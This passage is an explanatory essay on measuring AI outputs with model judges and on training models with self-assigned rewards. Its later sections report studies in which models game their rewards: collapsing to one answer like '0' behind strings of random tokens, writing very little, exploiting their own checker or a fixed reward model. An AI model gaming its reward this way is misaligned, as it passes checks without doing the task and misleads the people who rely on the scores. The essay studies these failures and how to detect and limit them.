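*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many verdicts with a few true labels. Write s = 1 for an output that is truly right and s = 0 for one that is wrong. Write s̃ = 1 if the judge passes the output and s̃ = 0 if it doesn't. The judge grades N + n outputs, and experts label a random n of them. The estimate of the generator's true score is

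θ = (1/N) Σ s̃ᵢ + (1/n) Σ (sⱼ − s̃ⱼ)

The first term is the judge's pass rate on the N outputs without true labels. The second is the average of the true label minus the judge's verdict on the n outputs that have both, so it estimates the judge's bias with the sign reversed. Adding the two terms cancels the bias on average, whatever its size.

Suppose a generator is right 90% of the time, and a judge passes 90% of right answers and rejects 40% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, the judge passes 810 right ones and 60 wrong ones, and rejects 90 right ones and 40 wrong ones. It therefore agrees with the true labels 85% of the time and passes 87% of outputs. Now suppose it passes 87% of 10,000 unlabeled outputs, and that in a labeled sample of 200, experts find 181 right answers while the judge passes 173. The correction is 8/200, or 4 points, and adding it to the 87% pass rate gives an estimate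 of 91%.

This estimate is unbiased but not very precise. With enough verdicts, the first term has almost no random error, so the variance of the estimate is the variance of s − s̃ divided by n, here 0.149/n. Ignoring the judge and averaging the experts' labels would give a variance of 0.09/n. Using the judge makes the estimate less precise because the judge and the experts disagree on 15% of outputs, while the generator is wrong on only 10%.

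A later version of the method uses only part of the correction:

θ = average true label + λ × (pass rate on unlabeled outputs − pass rate on labeled outputs)

Setting λ = 1 gives the first formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The difference in brackets suggests whether the labeled sample was harder or easier than the rest. In the example, the judge passed 86.5% of the labeled outputs and 87% of the others, so the sample may have been slightly hard and the estimate should rise a little. When N is much larger than n, the best λ is the covariance of s and s̃ divided by the variance of s̃. Here it is 0.24, which raises the estimate from the experts' 90.5% to 90.6%.

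### The factor-of-two limit

Let ρ be the correlation between true and proxy scores. With the best λ and unlimited verdicts, n true labels are worth as much as

n × 1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. Put another way, the judge saves a share ρ² of the labels. In the example,

ρ² = (0.81 − 0.9 × 0.87)² / (0.09 × 0.1131) = 0.07

The numerator is the squared covariance. The covariance is the difference between how often an output is both right and passed (81%) and how often that would happen if the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the truth. The denominator is the product of the variances of s and s̃. A developer who needed 1,000 labels without the judge would still need about 930 with it.

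Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same data. The proof assumes that the labeled outputs are a random sample and that the method works from the scores alone, without modelling how the judge's errors depend on the question. Their main theorem then limits ρ² itself:

if 0.5 ≤ agreement rate ≤ the generator's true score, then ρ² ≤ 0.5.

Under this condition, a judge can therefore at best halve the number of true labels needed. The condition holds for a new model that is better than any available judge, if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

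A favourable case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a generator is right on 950 of 1,000 outputs, and a judge flags all 50 wrong ones along with 50 right ones. Its agreement rate is 95%, the highest the condition allows. But half of the flagged outputs are right, and the developer still needs experts to find that out. This judge saves 47% of the labels. A judge that makes as many mistakes but misses some of the wrong answers saves less. The three models that the judge ranked backwards are a much worse case. For yes-or-no questions and a generator that is right wherever the judge is, the saving is at most a ninth.

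A judge's agreement rate is a poor guide to how many labels it saves. If a generator is right 95% of the time, a judge that passes 95% of outputs at random will agree with the true label 90.5% of the time. Its bias is zero, yet it saves no labels. In the solar-cell experiment of Han and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 without the answer key had an agreement rate of 84.9%, almost the same as the judge in the worked example. But the published error rates imply a ρ² of about 0.31 across the six set-ups combined, so Claude could have saved about 31% of the labels, compared with 7% for the judge in the worked example. Most answers in that experiment were wrong, and Claude rejected nearly nine in ten of those.

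Dorner and colleagues suggest a better guide, *balanced agreement*, which is the average of the judge's success rates on right and wrong outputs. It is 50% for the judge that passes outputs at random, 65% for the one in the worked example, and 79% for Claude. It also gives upper and lower bounds on ρ², and in their tests the true value was close to the lower bound.

### What the tests found

The tests used models from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU, the researchers used one model's answers as the answer key for grading another and calculated 1/(1 − ρ²) for each pair. This value was often well below two, even when a stronger model judged a weaker one. It reached or exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model.

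The MT-Bench test used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the human experts'. The factor came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it. The theorem does not guarantee this for the weaker models, whose win rates were lower than GPT-4's agreement rate with the experts. But a similar factor is easy to derive. If a model wins half its comparisons and the judge is right on 85% of both wins and losses, ρ² is 0.49 and the factor is 1.96. The MT-Bench calculation left out every comparison that the experts or GPT-4 called a tie, which probably made GPT-4 look more accurate, since it had matched the experts poorly on most ties.

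A judge can also report a probability instead of a pass or fail, which gives the estimator more information. When Dorner and colleagues used the probabilities that Llama-3.1-405B assigned to each answer, the factor rose for every model it judged. It stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 and slightly exceeded two for Llama-3-70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge. The theorem for probabilities is narrower because it covers only prediction-powered inference, not every unbiased method.

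Other researchers have also found limited savings. In 2018 Arun Chaganty and colleagues used an equivalent method with the automatic text metrics of the time and saved about 10% of the labels. Dorner and colleagues report that later work with language models as judges rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50% and never doubled it.

These measurements may not hold for newer judges, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are current. The limit stops applying only if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the generator it grades, and generators are improving too.

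### Ways around the limit

The limit no longer applies when judging is much easier than the task (a large *generation-verification gap*). Suppose the judge in the worked example passed 99% of right answers and rejected 95% of wrong ones. Then ρ² would be 0.85, and about 150 labels combined with the judge's grades would give as precise an estimate as 1,000 labels alone. More generally, if the judge's error rate is a fraction ε of the generator's, the limit for prediction-powered inference is 2/ε. For example, a judge that errs half as often as the generator could make each label worth up to four labels used alone.

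A specialised judge could reach that level on a task with plenty of training data, even if no general-purpose model can. Dorner and colleagues also point out that many companies will deploy weaker models to save money. A leading model can often judge these weaker models while making far fewer mistakes than they do, and evaluating them cheaply is still useful.

A developer can also choose which outputs to label. The theorems assume a uniform random sample, but *stratified sampling* divides the outputs into groups, spends more labels on the uncertain groups, and weights the results by group size. In the worked example, 31% of the outputs the judge rejects are wrong, compared with 7% of those it passes. Rejected outputs make up 13% of the total. Giving them 21% of the labels would raise the saving from 7% to about 13%, so the developer would still need most of the labels. Dorner and colleagues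 found in experiments that, for the strongest models, adding a judge to stratified sampling rarely did better than doubling the labels.

Someone who only wants to know which of two generators is better can estimate the difference between their scores directly, with values of λ chosen for that pair. This can be more precise, because some of the errors in the two scores cancel. But using different values of λ for different pairs can produce a circular ranking, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

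Replacing the model judge with cheap human graders doesn't avoid the problem, because the same mathematics applies to any proxy. If the majority vote of a group of crowdworkers is less accurate than the model they grade, their labels have little value compared with an expert's.

### Correcting with known error rates

All of this assumes that the developer has to measure the judge's errors afresh for each generator. If the error rates are already known, a simpler correction needs no new labels. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening, where a test's results overstate or understate how common a disease is. With p for the share of right outputs the judge passes and q for the share of wrong outputs it rejects, the equation for the pass rate rearranges to

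b = (pass rate + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

In medical terms, p is the test's sensitivity and q is its specificity. For the judge in the worked example, (0.87 + 0.4 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.4 − 1) = 0.27/0.3 = 0.9, which is the generator's true score. The verdicts could not have determined that score without p and q.

The correction magnifies errors because it divides by a small number, here 0.3. An error of one point in the pass rate becomes an error of more than three points in the score, and errors in p and q grow in the same way. Suppose a developer estimates p and q from 500 labeled outputs of an earlier generator, 450 right and 50 wrong. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge and unchanged error rates, the new generator's score would have a standard error of about 4.8 points. Labeling 500 of the new generator's outputs instead would give a standard error of 1.3 points. The correction is worth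 using only if the developer reuses p and q for many generators.

But the error rates may change from one generator to the next. Suppose a new generator is right 95% of the time, partly because it solves harder problems that the judge can't follow. The judge therefore passes only 85% of the generator's right answers instead of 90%. The pass rate is then 83.75%, which the formula, using the old error rates, corrects to 79%. That is eleven points below the old generator's score, even though the new generator is five points better.

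Using the same p and q for every generator also can't correct a ranking. If p + q is greater than 1, the formula only shifts and stretches the pass rates, so the generators stay in the order the judge put them in.

The correction can still work well when the generators and the task are similar enough. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, an educational-technology centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. Judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The correction divides by the sum of these two rates minus one, which is only about 0.2 here.

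A majority vote hardly helped, reducing the largest error in any generator's score from 17.6% to 14.8%. If each of 14 judges rejects a quarter of the invalid outputs, an invalid output receives three or four rejections on average, far short of a majority. Treating an output as invalid once four judges rejected it reduced the largest error to 2.8%. This rule suits judges that approve too many invalid outputs, but true labels are needed to establish that they do.

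The most accurate method in AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* was a regression that models each judge's success rates on valid and invalid outputs. Calibrating it on human labels for five generators took about 200 hours of work and reduced the largest error to 1.2%. All the generators did the same task on the same programs, so conditions were about as favourable as they get for a judge's error rates to carry over from one generator to another.

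### Auditing judges in 2026

Companies that promote AI judges now also advise developers to audit them. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, October 2026) describes a three-part method from Google. Developers should first have the judge score the same output several times and look for large swings, which suggest an ambiguous rubric. Second, they should compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Third, they should use several judges, either giving each a single criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the mark for accuracy, or running at least two models on the same output.

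Only the comparison with experts brings in an independent reference. Similarly, of the three checks Microsoft recommends (agreement with people, consistency over repeated runs, and agreement between different judge models), only agreement with people does so. Google suggests that comparing two models can reveal declining quality without immediate human review. It can if only one model changes, but if both start to miss the same new kind of mistake, their agreement will stay high.

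Correcting for chance matters because most outputs in a test set may be good. Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Build an expert judge* describes a hypothetical test set in which 90% of the items deserve a pass, and a judge that passes everything. That judge's agreement rate would be 90%, higher than the 85% of the judge in the worked example, although it never finds an error. Cohen's kappa is 0 for the judge that passes everything and 0.26 for the other, so it ranks them correctly and shows that even the better one is weak.

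Norman (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, evaluated judges on agreement, consistency and bias, and drew up a minimum protocol for validating them. Each property needs its own test, because a consistent judge may still be biased. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would pass any test that repeated the same prompt, but swapping the order of the answers would reveal its bias.

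Comparing only the verdicts from repeated runs can miss other problems. In *The Stability Trap* (2026), judges checked whether AI systems for human-resources work had followed their instructions. The verdicts agreed across runs more than 99% of the time, but on instructions that involved counting, the stability of the reasoning behind them was as low as about 19%, because the judges made up numbers. A developer who used those explanations to fix the system would get a different one from each run.

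An audit can also lead to a better judge. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* compared nine ways of reducing bias in five judge models. The best combination, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 71.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.549. The same strategy raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points to 69.5%. The largest bias was a preference for certain formatting, while the much-studied effect of answer order was small. These gains are useful, but a judge with 71% agreement still needs checking against true labels.

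Some apparent failures of a judge come from what the developer shows it. ITmedia's *AIエージェントの行動が「適切か暴走か」をどう見極める？* reports on a blog post of 16 October 2026, in which Google described its tests of a coding agent that manages cloud services. The judge read only the agent's final message. In a test with 11 prompts, it wrongly failed three runs that had met the criteria. An agent might, for instance, check a command's syntax before running it but not mention the check in its message. Google addressed this by giving the judge the record of the agent's actions. A labeled sample would have shown that the judge was too strict, but no statistical correction would have fixed those three verdicts.

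Tools for this kind of testing are becoming available. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), published at the research organisation RAND, presents one. An audit is most useful to others if it reports the judge's success rates on right and wrong outputs separately. Readers can calculate the agreement rate, kappa, judge bias and ρ² from these two rates and the generator's true score, but they cannot recover the two rates from any one of those four measures alone.

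### Why reference labels need refreshing

True labels show how accurately one version of a judge graded one generator on one set of questions. If any of these changes, the error rates estimated from the labels may no longer be correct, even if the labels themselves are. According to ITmedia, Google therefore advises developers to keep a "golden set" of tasks for which experts have specified the expected behavior, and to repeat the evaluation as the model, its tools and the software around it change.

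Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, show how an outdated reference can mislead, using a simulator without any language models. They set up a detector with data from one level of customer demand, then ran it on 45 fault-free batches of data from three levels. It raised an alarm on 29 of them, an apparent false-alarm rate of 64%. But all 29 were among the 30 batches that did not match the reference data. The alarms meant that conditions had changed and the reference needed recomputing. Zhu and Chang checked only that their procedure for recomputing it runs correctly, so the experiment is stronger evidence that an outdated reference causes these alarms than that recomputing it prevents them.

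Labels also become a less reliable test of the judge as developers reuse them. Each time developers revise the judge's prompt and keep the version that best matches the labels, they fit the judge a little more closely to that sample. Suppose they try 50 prompts on the same 200 labeled outputs, and each prompt has a true agreement rate of 85%. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of them will typically score about 91% by luck. Real prompts tend to fail on the same outputs, which makes the effect smaller, but a fair estimate still needs labels that played no part in choosing the prompt. Labeled examples that developers put into the judge's prompt, as the Chrome guide recommends, can't be used for that estimate either.

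A refresh has to be large enough to detect a change. In a random sample of 200 outputs from a generator that is right 90% of the time, only about 20 will be wrong. If the judge rejects 8 of those 20, its true rejection rate for wrong outputs could be from about 19% to 64%, so a fall from 40% to 25% could easily go unnoticed. Labeling extra outputs that the judge rejects finds more wrong answers per label, but the errors the judge misses are all among the outputs it accepts.

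Experts disagree with one another too, so developers must decide how many should label each output. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, based on five sets of human ratings. About 1,000 ratings were often enough to compare two models reliably if they were split well between items and raters. The researchers needed more than ten people per item to capture the full range of opinion, but covering many items with a few people each was better for measuring agreement with the majority verdict, which is how most audits use labels.

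The new labels must also be independent of the judge. People tend to move toward a suggested answer, as the MT-Bench graders did when they saw GPT-4's verdict. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given*, an opinion article, cites a controlled study in which crowdworkers labeled items with and without a model's suggestions. The suggestions made the workers more confident and moved their labels toward the model's choices, but did not make them faster. The same model then scored higher when the researchers tested it against those labels. A developer who refreshes labels by having people approve the judge's verdicts will therefore underestimate the judge's errors and correct too little for them.

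## Training a model on rewards it assigns itself

True labels cost money every time developers refresh them, and for some problems nobody has the answer. Some researchers therefore train models on rewards computed from the models' own outputs instead of from labels. In several experiments, these self-assigned rewards at first raised accuracy about as fast as rewards based on correct answers. In some of them, accuracy later collapsed while the reward kept rising.

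### Verdicts, votes and confidence

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model both to write answers and to judge them. The model wrote several answers to a prompt and scored them. The researchers paired a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one and trained the model with *direct preference optimization*, which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The updated model then wrote and scored the next set of answers.

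After three rounds of training on rewards it assigned itself, Meta's Llama 2 70B ranked above Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. Yuan and colleagues report that it also became better at scoring. But AlpacaEval 2.0 uses another version of GPT-4 to judge the answers, so the result mainly shows that a second model also rated the new answers highly. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that such methods perform poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge each step of a solution instead.

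Majority voting suits questions with a short final answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, sample 32 solutions to each problem and use the most common final answer as the label. Each solution earns a reward of 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 if it doesn't, and reinforcement learning then updates the model. The updated model's solutions determine the labels for the next problems.

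A confidence reward measures how probable the model found its own words, without comparing answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, review several versions. For an answer whose n tokens had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, one version is the product

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

and another is the average log-probability of a token. This average is the logarithm of perplexity with the sign reversed, so the familiarity that seems to sway judges becomes the goal of training. Other versions reward the model for concentrating its probabilities on a few tokens at each step. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a reward equal to the log-probability of the whole answer. Although the paper labels this reward "LLM-as-a-Judge", it involves no written verdict, so the analysis applies to confidence rewards more directly than to Yuan and colleagues' method.

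### How voting sharpens a model

Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on 70% of questions. On the other 30%, it gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A single answer is right with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%. With enough samples, a majority vote is right on the first group of questions and wrong on the second, so its accuracy is 70%.

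Training rewards the majority answer, usually with a penalty on *KL divergence*, which measures how far the new model has moved from the old one. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. If β is the strength of the penalty and each round of training reaches its optimum, He and colleagues' formula for the majority answer amounts to

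new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 60% rises to 80%, 92% and 97% in three rounds. On the harder questions, where the majority answer is wrong, the right answer falls from 40% to 20%, 8% and 3%. Real updates make smaller changes in each round but move toward the same result.

| | One answer | Majority vote | At least one right in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54% | 70% | 99% |
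| After training | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Training made the model's single answers as accurate as its votes over 32 answers had been, which is useful because generating one answer takes much less compute than generating 32. But voting had already reached 70% accuracy without any training. On the harder questions, the model no longer produces the right answer, so a better judge introduced later will have no correct one to select.

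This is *sharpening*, in which training concentrates probability on the answers a model already preferred. He et al. prove that majority-vote training converges this way for a single question, assuming that the winning answer never changes and that each update makes it more probable. They extend the analysis to confidence rewards. They also used a confidence reward to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

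The room for improvement is the generation-verification gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure it by having a model filter its own answers:

gap = accuracy of the answers it keeps − accuracy of all its answers

With voting as the filter, the gap in the example is 70 − 54 = 16 points before training. After training, the model gives the same answer every time, so the filter has nothing to choose between and the gap is zero.

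Song and colleagues found a similar limit when models filtered their answers by their own verdicts. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy gained by filtering fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and the gain lasted no longer in larger models. After training, the models were more likely to produce at least one right answer in a few samples, but less likely to do so in many samples. Two of the models initially improved by more than the filter could explain, because training had also taught them to put the answer in the required format.

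The gap varies widely by task. For factual questions, it was below one percentage point in every Qwen-2 model, even though the largest answered 41% of them correctly. A model that never learned a fact can't recognise it in an answer either. For small sudoku puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve, the largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% and gained 17 points by filtering. The three smaller models gained essentially nothing because they couldn't reliably check solutions.

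### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on competition problems outside its training set. With two training sets, of 12,000 and 919 problems, training by majority vote reached about the same peak accuracy as training on the correct answers. With the 17,398 harder problems in the DAPO set, accuracy climbed just as fast at first, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates, and then fell sharply. The peak was about twice the starting model's accuracy and 75% of what training on correct answers eventually reached.

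At the same point, the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped. The researchers read the outputs and found strings of almost random tokens followed by the same final answer to nearly every question.

In the worked example, the starting model earns an average reward of 0.6. The sharpened model earns 1 and answers 70% of questions correctly. A model that answers "0" to every question also earns 1 but gets almost none right, so the reward does not distinguish it from the sharpened model.

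Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, use the same example of a model that always answers "0". To address this, they reward the reasoning as well as the answer. At each step of a solution, they check to which of the sampled final answers the model assigns the highest probability. A solution receives a higher reward if its own final answer becomes the most probable early and remains so. With this reward, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 51.8% when the reward used correct answers. However, a solution in which "0" is the most probable answer from the first step is also perfectly consistent. The researchers add a bonus for less predictable steps to keep the answers varied.

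He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five self-assigned rewards and tuned the settings for each. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 updates. One reward, the product of token probabilities, favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer gets a reward of 0.35 and a hundred-token answer gets 0.00003, so the model learned to write very little. Rewards that average over tokens remove that incentive but favour repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. The model declined more slowly when trained with voting or one of the confidence rewards.

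The timing of the collapse might predict how much a model gains from training on correct answers. Across seven models, those that collapsed later under majority voting gained more, so He and colleagues propose using the collapse as an efficient way to choose a model. They say this requires no labels. But they define collapse as the point where reward accuracy, the match between the model's reward and the true one, falls below 1%, and measuring reward accuracy requires labels.

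In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such results carry over to other models by training Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 questions. Majority voting produced lasting gains on mathematics and science questions, but only for a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. A general-purpose Qwen model improved at science for a while, then collapsed after 500 updates as its answers converged on a single output. Rewarding confidence led to collapse in every setting.

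The difference seems to come largely from earlier training. Rahman and colleagues continued pretraining the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning. Majority voting then produced substantial gains. It did not help when they fine-tuned the model on the same problems with only the final solutions. They suggest that a model needs reasoning that supports its answers before it can learn from weak rewards. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the comparison of training methods, because they relied on a model to judge whether the reasoning supported the answers.

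Shafayat and colleagues delayed or avoided collapse in three ways. The first, stopping training at the right moment, worked well. Labels for 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, provided a small reference signal that was enough to identify that moment. The second, training only on the one-third of problems where the votes agreed most, needed no labels and remained stable through three passes over the data. The third used the starting model's votes as labels and never updated them. A model that answers "0" to everything then earns almost no reward, because the stored labels differ from question to question.

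Very small training sets also helped prevent reward hacking. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 updates, while sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. With few problems, the model's sampled answers to each one soon agree, so they all earn the same reward and there is nothing left to reinforce. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a large set keeps supplying problems on which the model is still unsure, which favours any habit that makes its answers agree on every problem.

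### Why wrong votes can still help

Sharpening does not explain all the gains from this kind of training. He et al. selected 32 problems on which the model's majority vote was wrong and trained it with those votes as labels. Its accuracy on other competition problems still rose, although almost none of the labels were correct.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. Training combines the effects of hundreds of questions into one change to weights that they all share, whereas the sharpening argument treats each question as if it had its own model. Each question contributes a *gradient*, a list of small proposed changes to the weights. In the paper's measurements, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore does little damage unless wrong labels on many questions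 push the weights in a common direction.

For B gradients of length 1 whose average pairwise alignment is ρ (0 if their directions are unrelated, 1 if they are identical),

length of the sum = √(B(1 + (B − 1)ρ))

Unrelated gradients mostly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of B. Gradients that share even a slight common direction eventually grow in proportion to B. Suppose the correct gradients have an alignment of 0.02, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured in Qwen3-4B-Base, and the vote is wrong on 30% of questions. If each wrong vote adds an error of length 1, the total error, as a fraction of the correct update, is:

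| Questions per update | Unrelated errors | Errors with an alignment of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Larger batches make unrelated errors negligible, but if the errors share a direction, the fraction stays at or above 0.30 at any batch size.

Wilson and colleagues compared updates based on majority votes with updates based on correct answers, using the same sampled solutions, for five Qwen and Llama models. They compared the updates' directions by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Even two updates based on correct answers differ when they use different questions. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the cosine between two such updates was 0.606, and the cosine between a vote-based update and one based on correct answers was 0.600. After the researchers corrected for the choice of questions, the two kinds of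 update pointed the same way, within the margin of error, in all five models. In the first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but on 82% of them the vote-based update still pushed the model toward the right answer.

They then varied the pattern of the errors but not their number. Flipping 20% of the correct rewards at random did not change the direction of the update. Flipping the same share by a rule that took the reward from the longest correct solutions and gave it to the shortest incorrect ones lowered the cosine to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31%, the update pointed away from the correct one.

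The comparison looks a little better than it should because it covers only questions on which some sampled solutions were right and others wrong, 164 of the 256 in the Qwen batch. If every solution to a question is wrong, rewards based on correct answers don't change the model, but a vote can still reinforce the most common mistake.

The training runs were encouraging but short. Qwen3-4B-Base started with a wrong majority answer on 66 of 134 difficult test problems. After 20 updates using majority votes on other problems as rewards, its majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, roughly three times as many as resampling alone would produce. On a broader test of 500 problems, the accuracy of single answers rose by 23.7 percentage points when the model trained on votes and by 26.2 when it trained on correct answers. The accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote rose by only 2.6 points with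 votes and by 9.9 with correct answers. Training on votes therefore produced nearly all of the single-answer gain that correct answers did, but only about a quarter of the majority-vote gain. It seems to have mostly sharpened the model, making it give its existing majority answers more often, and taught it a little beyond that.

Wilson and colleagues also caution that Qwen models can improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. This may explain some of the gain in these experiments and in He and colleagues' test with wrong labels.

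### When errors stop cancelling

The optimistic and pessimistic results differ in whether the rewarded mistakes stay specific to individual questions. If a model wrongly answers 12 to one question and 5/7 to another, the two mistakes have little in common. But when it starts to favour "0" on every question, training rewards the same habit each time, and a larger batch only reinforces it. The collapses that Shafayat and colleagues observed were of this second kind.

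Training can turn the first situation into the second. At the start, a general habit such as answering "0" is too rare to win votes. Once it wins some, each update makes it more common. Wilson and colleagues saw a possible early sign of this over nine updates. The errors in successive updates were slightly aligned and accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would.

Their runs may have ended before a collapse could develop. They lasted 20 updates of 256 questions each, or 5,120 questions in total. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per update, and their model peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 questions. The models and training sets differ, but by this rough comparison, the errors were found to be harmless at a stage when Shafayat and colleagues' model was still improving too.

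Whether training on votes works also depends on the model. Wilson and colleagues found that votes gave the right direction for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one of the models that Rahman and colleagues could not improve with votes. But Llama's correct gradients were less aligned with one another. The published cosines imply that their common direction outweighs the differences between questions only when an update uses more than about 210 questions, compared with about 50 for Qwen3-4B-Base. Rahman and colleagues describe batches of 64, which may partly explain the failure, though a weak common direction would also slow training on correct answers.

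The two groups of results also lead to different practical advice, because each approach guards against a different failure. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied questions, so that errors on repeated ones don't build up, while He and colleagues found that a few dozen repeated questions were safer than thousands. Repetition entrenches wrong answers to particular questions, but training runs out of disagreement to reward before the model learns a shortcut that works on every question. Fresh questions spread the errors out, but training keeps rewarding any such shortcut.

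The choice of which version of the model supplies the votes involves a similar trade-off. Stored votes from the starting model rule out the shortcut, but they can't improve as the model does. Shafayat and colleagues found that stored votes worked about as well as current votes and were more stable. Wilson and colleagues found that the starting model's votes were nearly as accurate as current ones but supplied much less of the correct update.

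### Optimising against a fixed reward

Before self-assigned rewards became common, developers usually trained a separate *reward model* on human preferences and kept it fixed while using it to train the language model. People supplied the reference signal once, when they stated their preferences. The language model could still learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this with one reward model, called "gold", in place of people. The gold model supplied the labels for a second reward model, and the language model trained against the second one. Because the gold model could score any output, the researchers could follow both rewards throughout. The second model's score kept improving, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed

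R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the penalty above. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The whole gain is gone at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the reward peaks at d = 2.7 and is back to its starting value at d = 7.4.

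At a given distance, adding a KL penalty raised the second model's score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Larger language models performed better overall, but their gold scores peaked at a similar distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure true quality and found that the curve also fits methods without a separate reward model. GPT-4 is itself another judge, so part of the rise or fall may come from its own preferences. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage where any further increase in the proxy reward lowers the true one.

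Wilson and colleagues' results suggest why a fixed reward can help at first and do harm later. An off-the-shelf reward model gave an update only about 11 degrees away from the correct one, but its errors were strongly aligned across questions because it favored the same kinds of answer on all of them. If the error stays the same across updates, each update moves the model further off course. The same would apply to a model judge that marks answers against a rubric. If the judge gives credit for "cites evidence" whenever an answer contains a citation, it will reward empty citations on every question.

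One advantage of a fixed reward over a vote is that the model being trained can't change it. Any mistakes in the fixed reward are there from the start, and the model has to find them to exploit them. A vote comes from the model itself, so the model can raise its reward by changing which answers count as right.

### Games, checked proofs and executed programs

A chess program that plays against itself still has an independent reference signal, even though one set of weights chooses the moves for both sides. The rules of chess determine who wins, and the program neither wrote them nor can alter them. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way, starting from random weights. Those weights contained no knowledge of good play, so whatever the program learned about it came from the rules, through the results of its games.

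Training on checked proofs works similarly, with a proof checker such as Lean providing the reference signal. He et al. cite DeepMind's AlphaProof, which trained on millions of mathematical problems that a program had translated into formal statements. A mistranslated problem does little harm, because finding a valid proof of the wrong statement is still practice in proving things.

The same approach works wherever answers are easy to check exactly. LADDER trains a model to find integrals, which are hard to find but easy to test by computing a few numerical values. Absolute Zero has a model write its own programming problems and runs the programs to obtain the answers, so the model can't control the answers, although it can still choose easy or pointless problems.

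A model that writes its own problems is in a closed loop if it also votes on the answers. R-Zero has one model write questions and another answer them, and it rewards answers that match the majority vote. The question-writing model gets the highest reward when the other model is about 50% confident. This keeps the questions challenging, but it also selects those for which the vote is the weakest evidence of the right answer.

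He and colleagues argue that outside checks can support much longer training, because a compiler doesn't become less reliable as the model improves. This is true of the compiler, but tests cover only the cases their author thought of, and a stronger model may find more ways to pass them with a faulty program.

They also tried a case between the two, in which Qwen models checked their own solutions and the verdicts were used as the reward. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. They group this with external rewards, but the loop is closed if the model's own verdict sets the reward. This loop has an advantage because checking the arithmetic is far easier than finding the combination. Around the 200th update, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checking, but their accuracy then recovered and performance on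 the puzzles kept improving. The result depended on how well the model followed instructions. A version of Qwen3-1.7B trained to follow instructions went from just above 60% to over 80% and worked with either of two checking prompts, while the base version learned with only one.

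## Judges trained on judges, and data filtered by models

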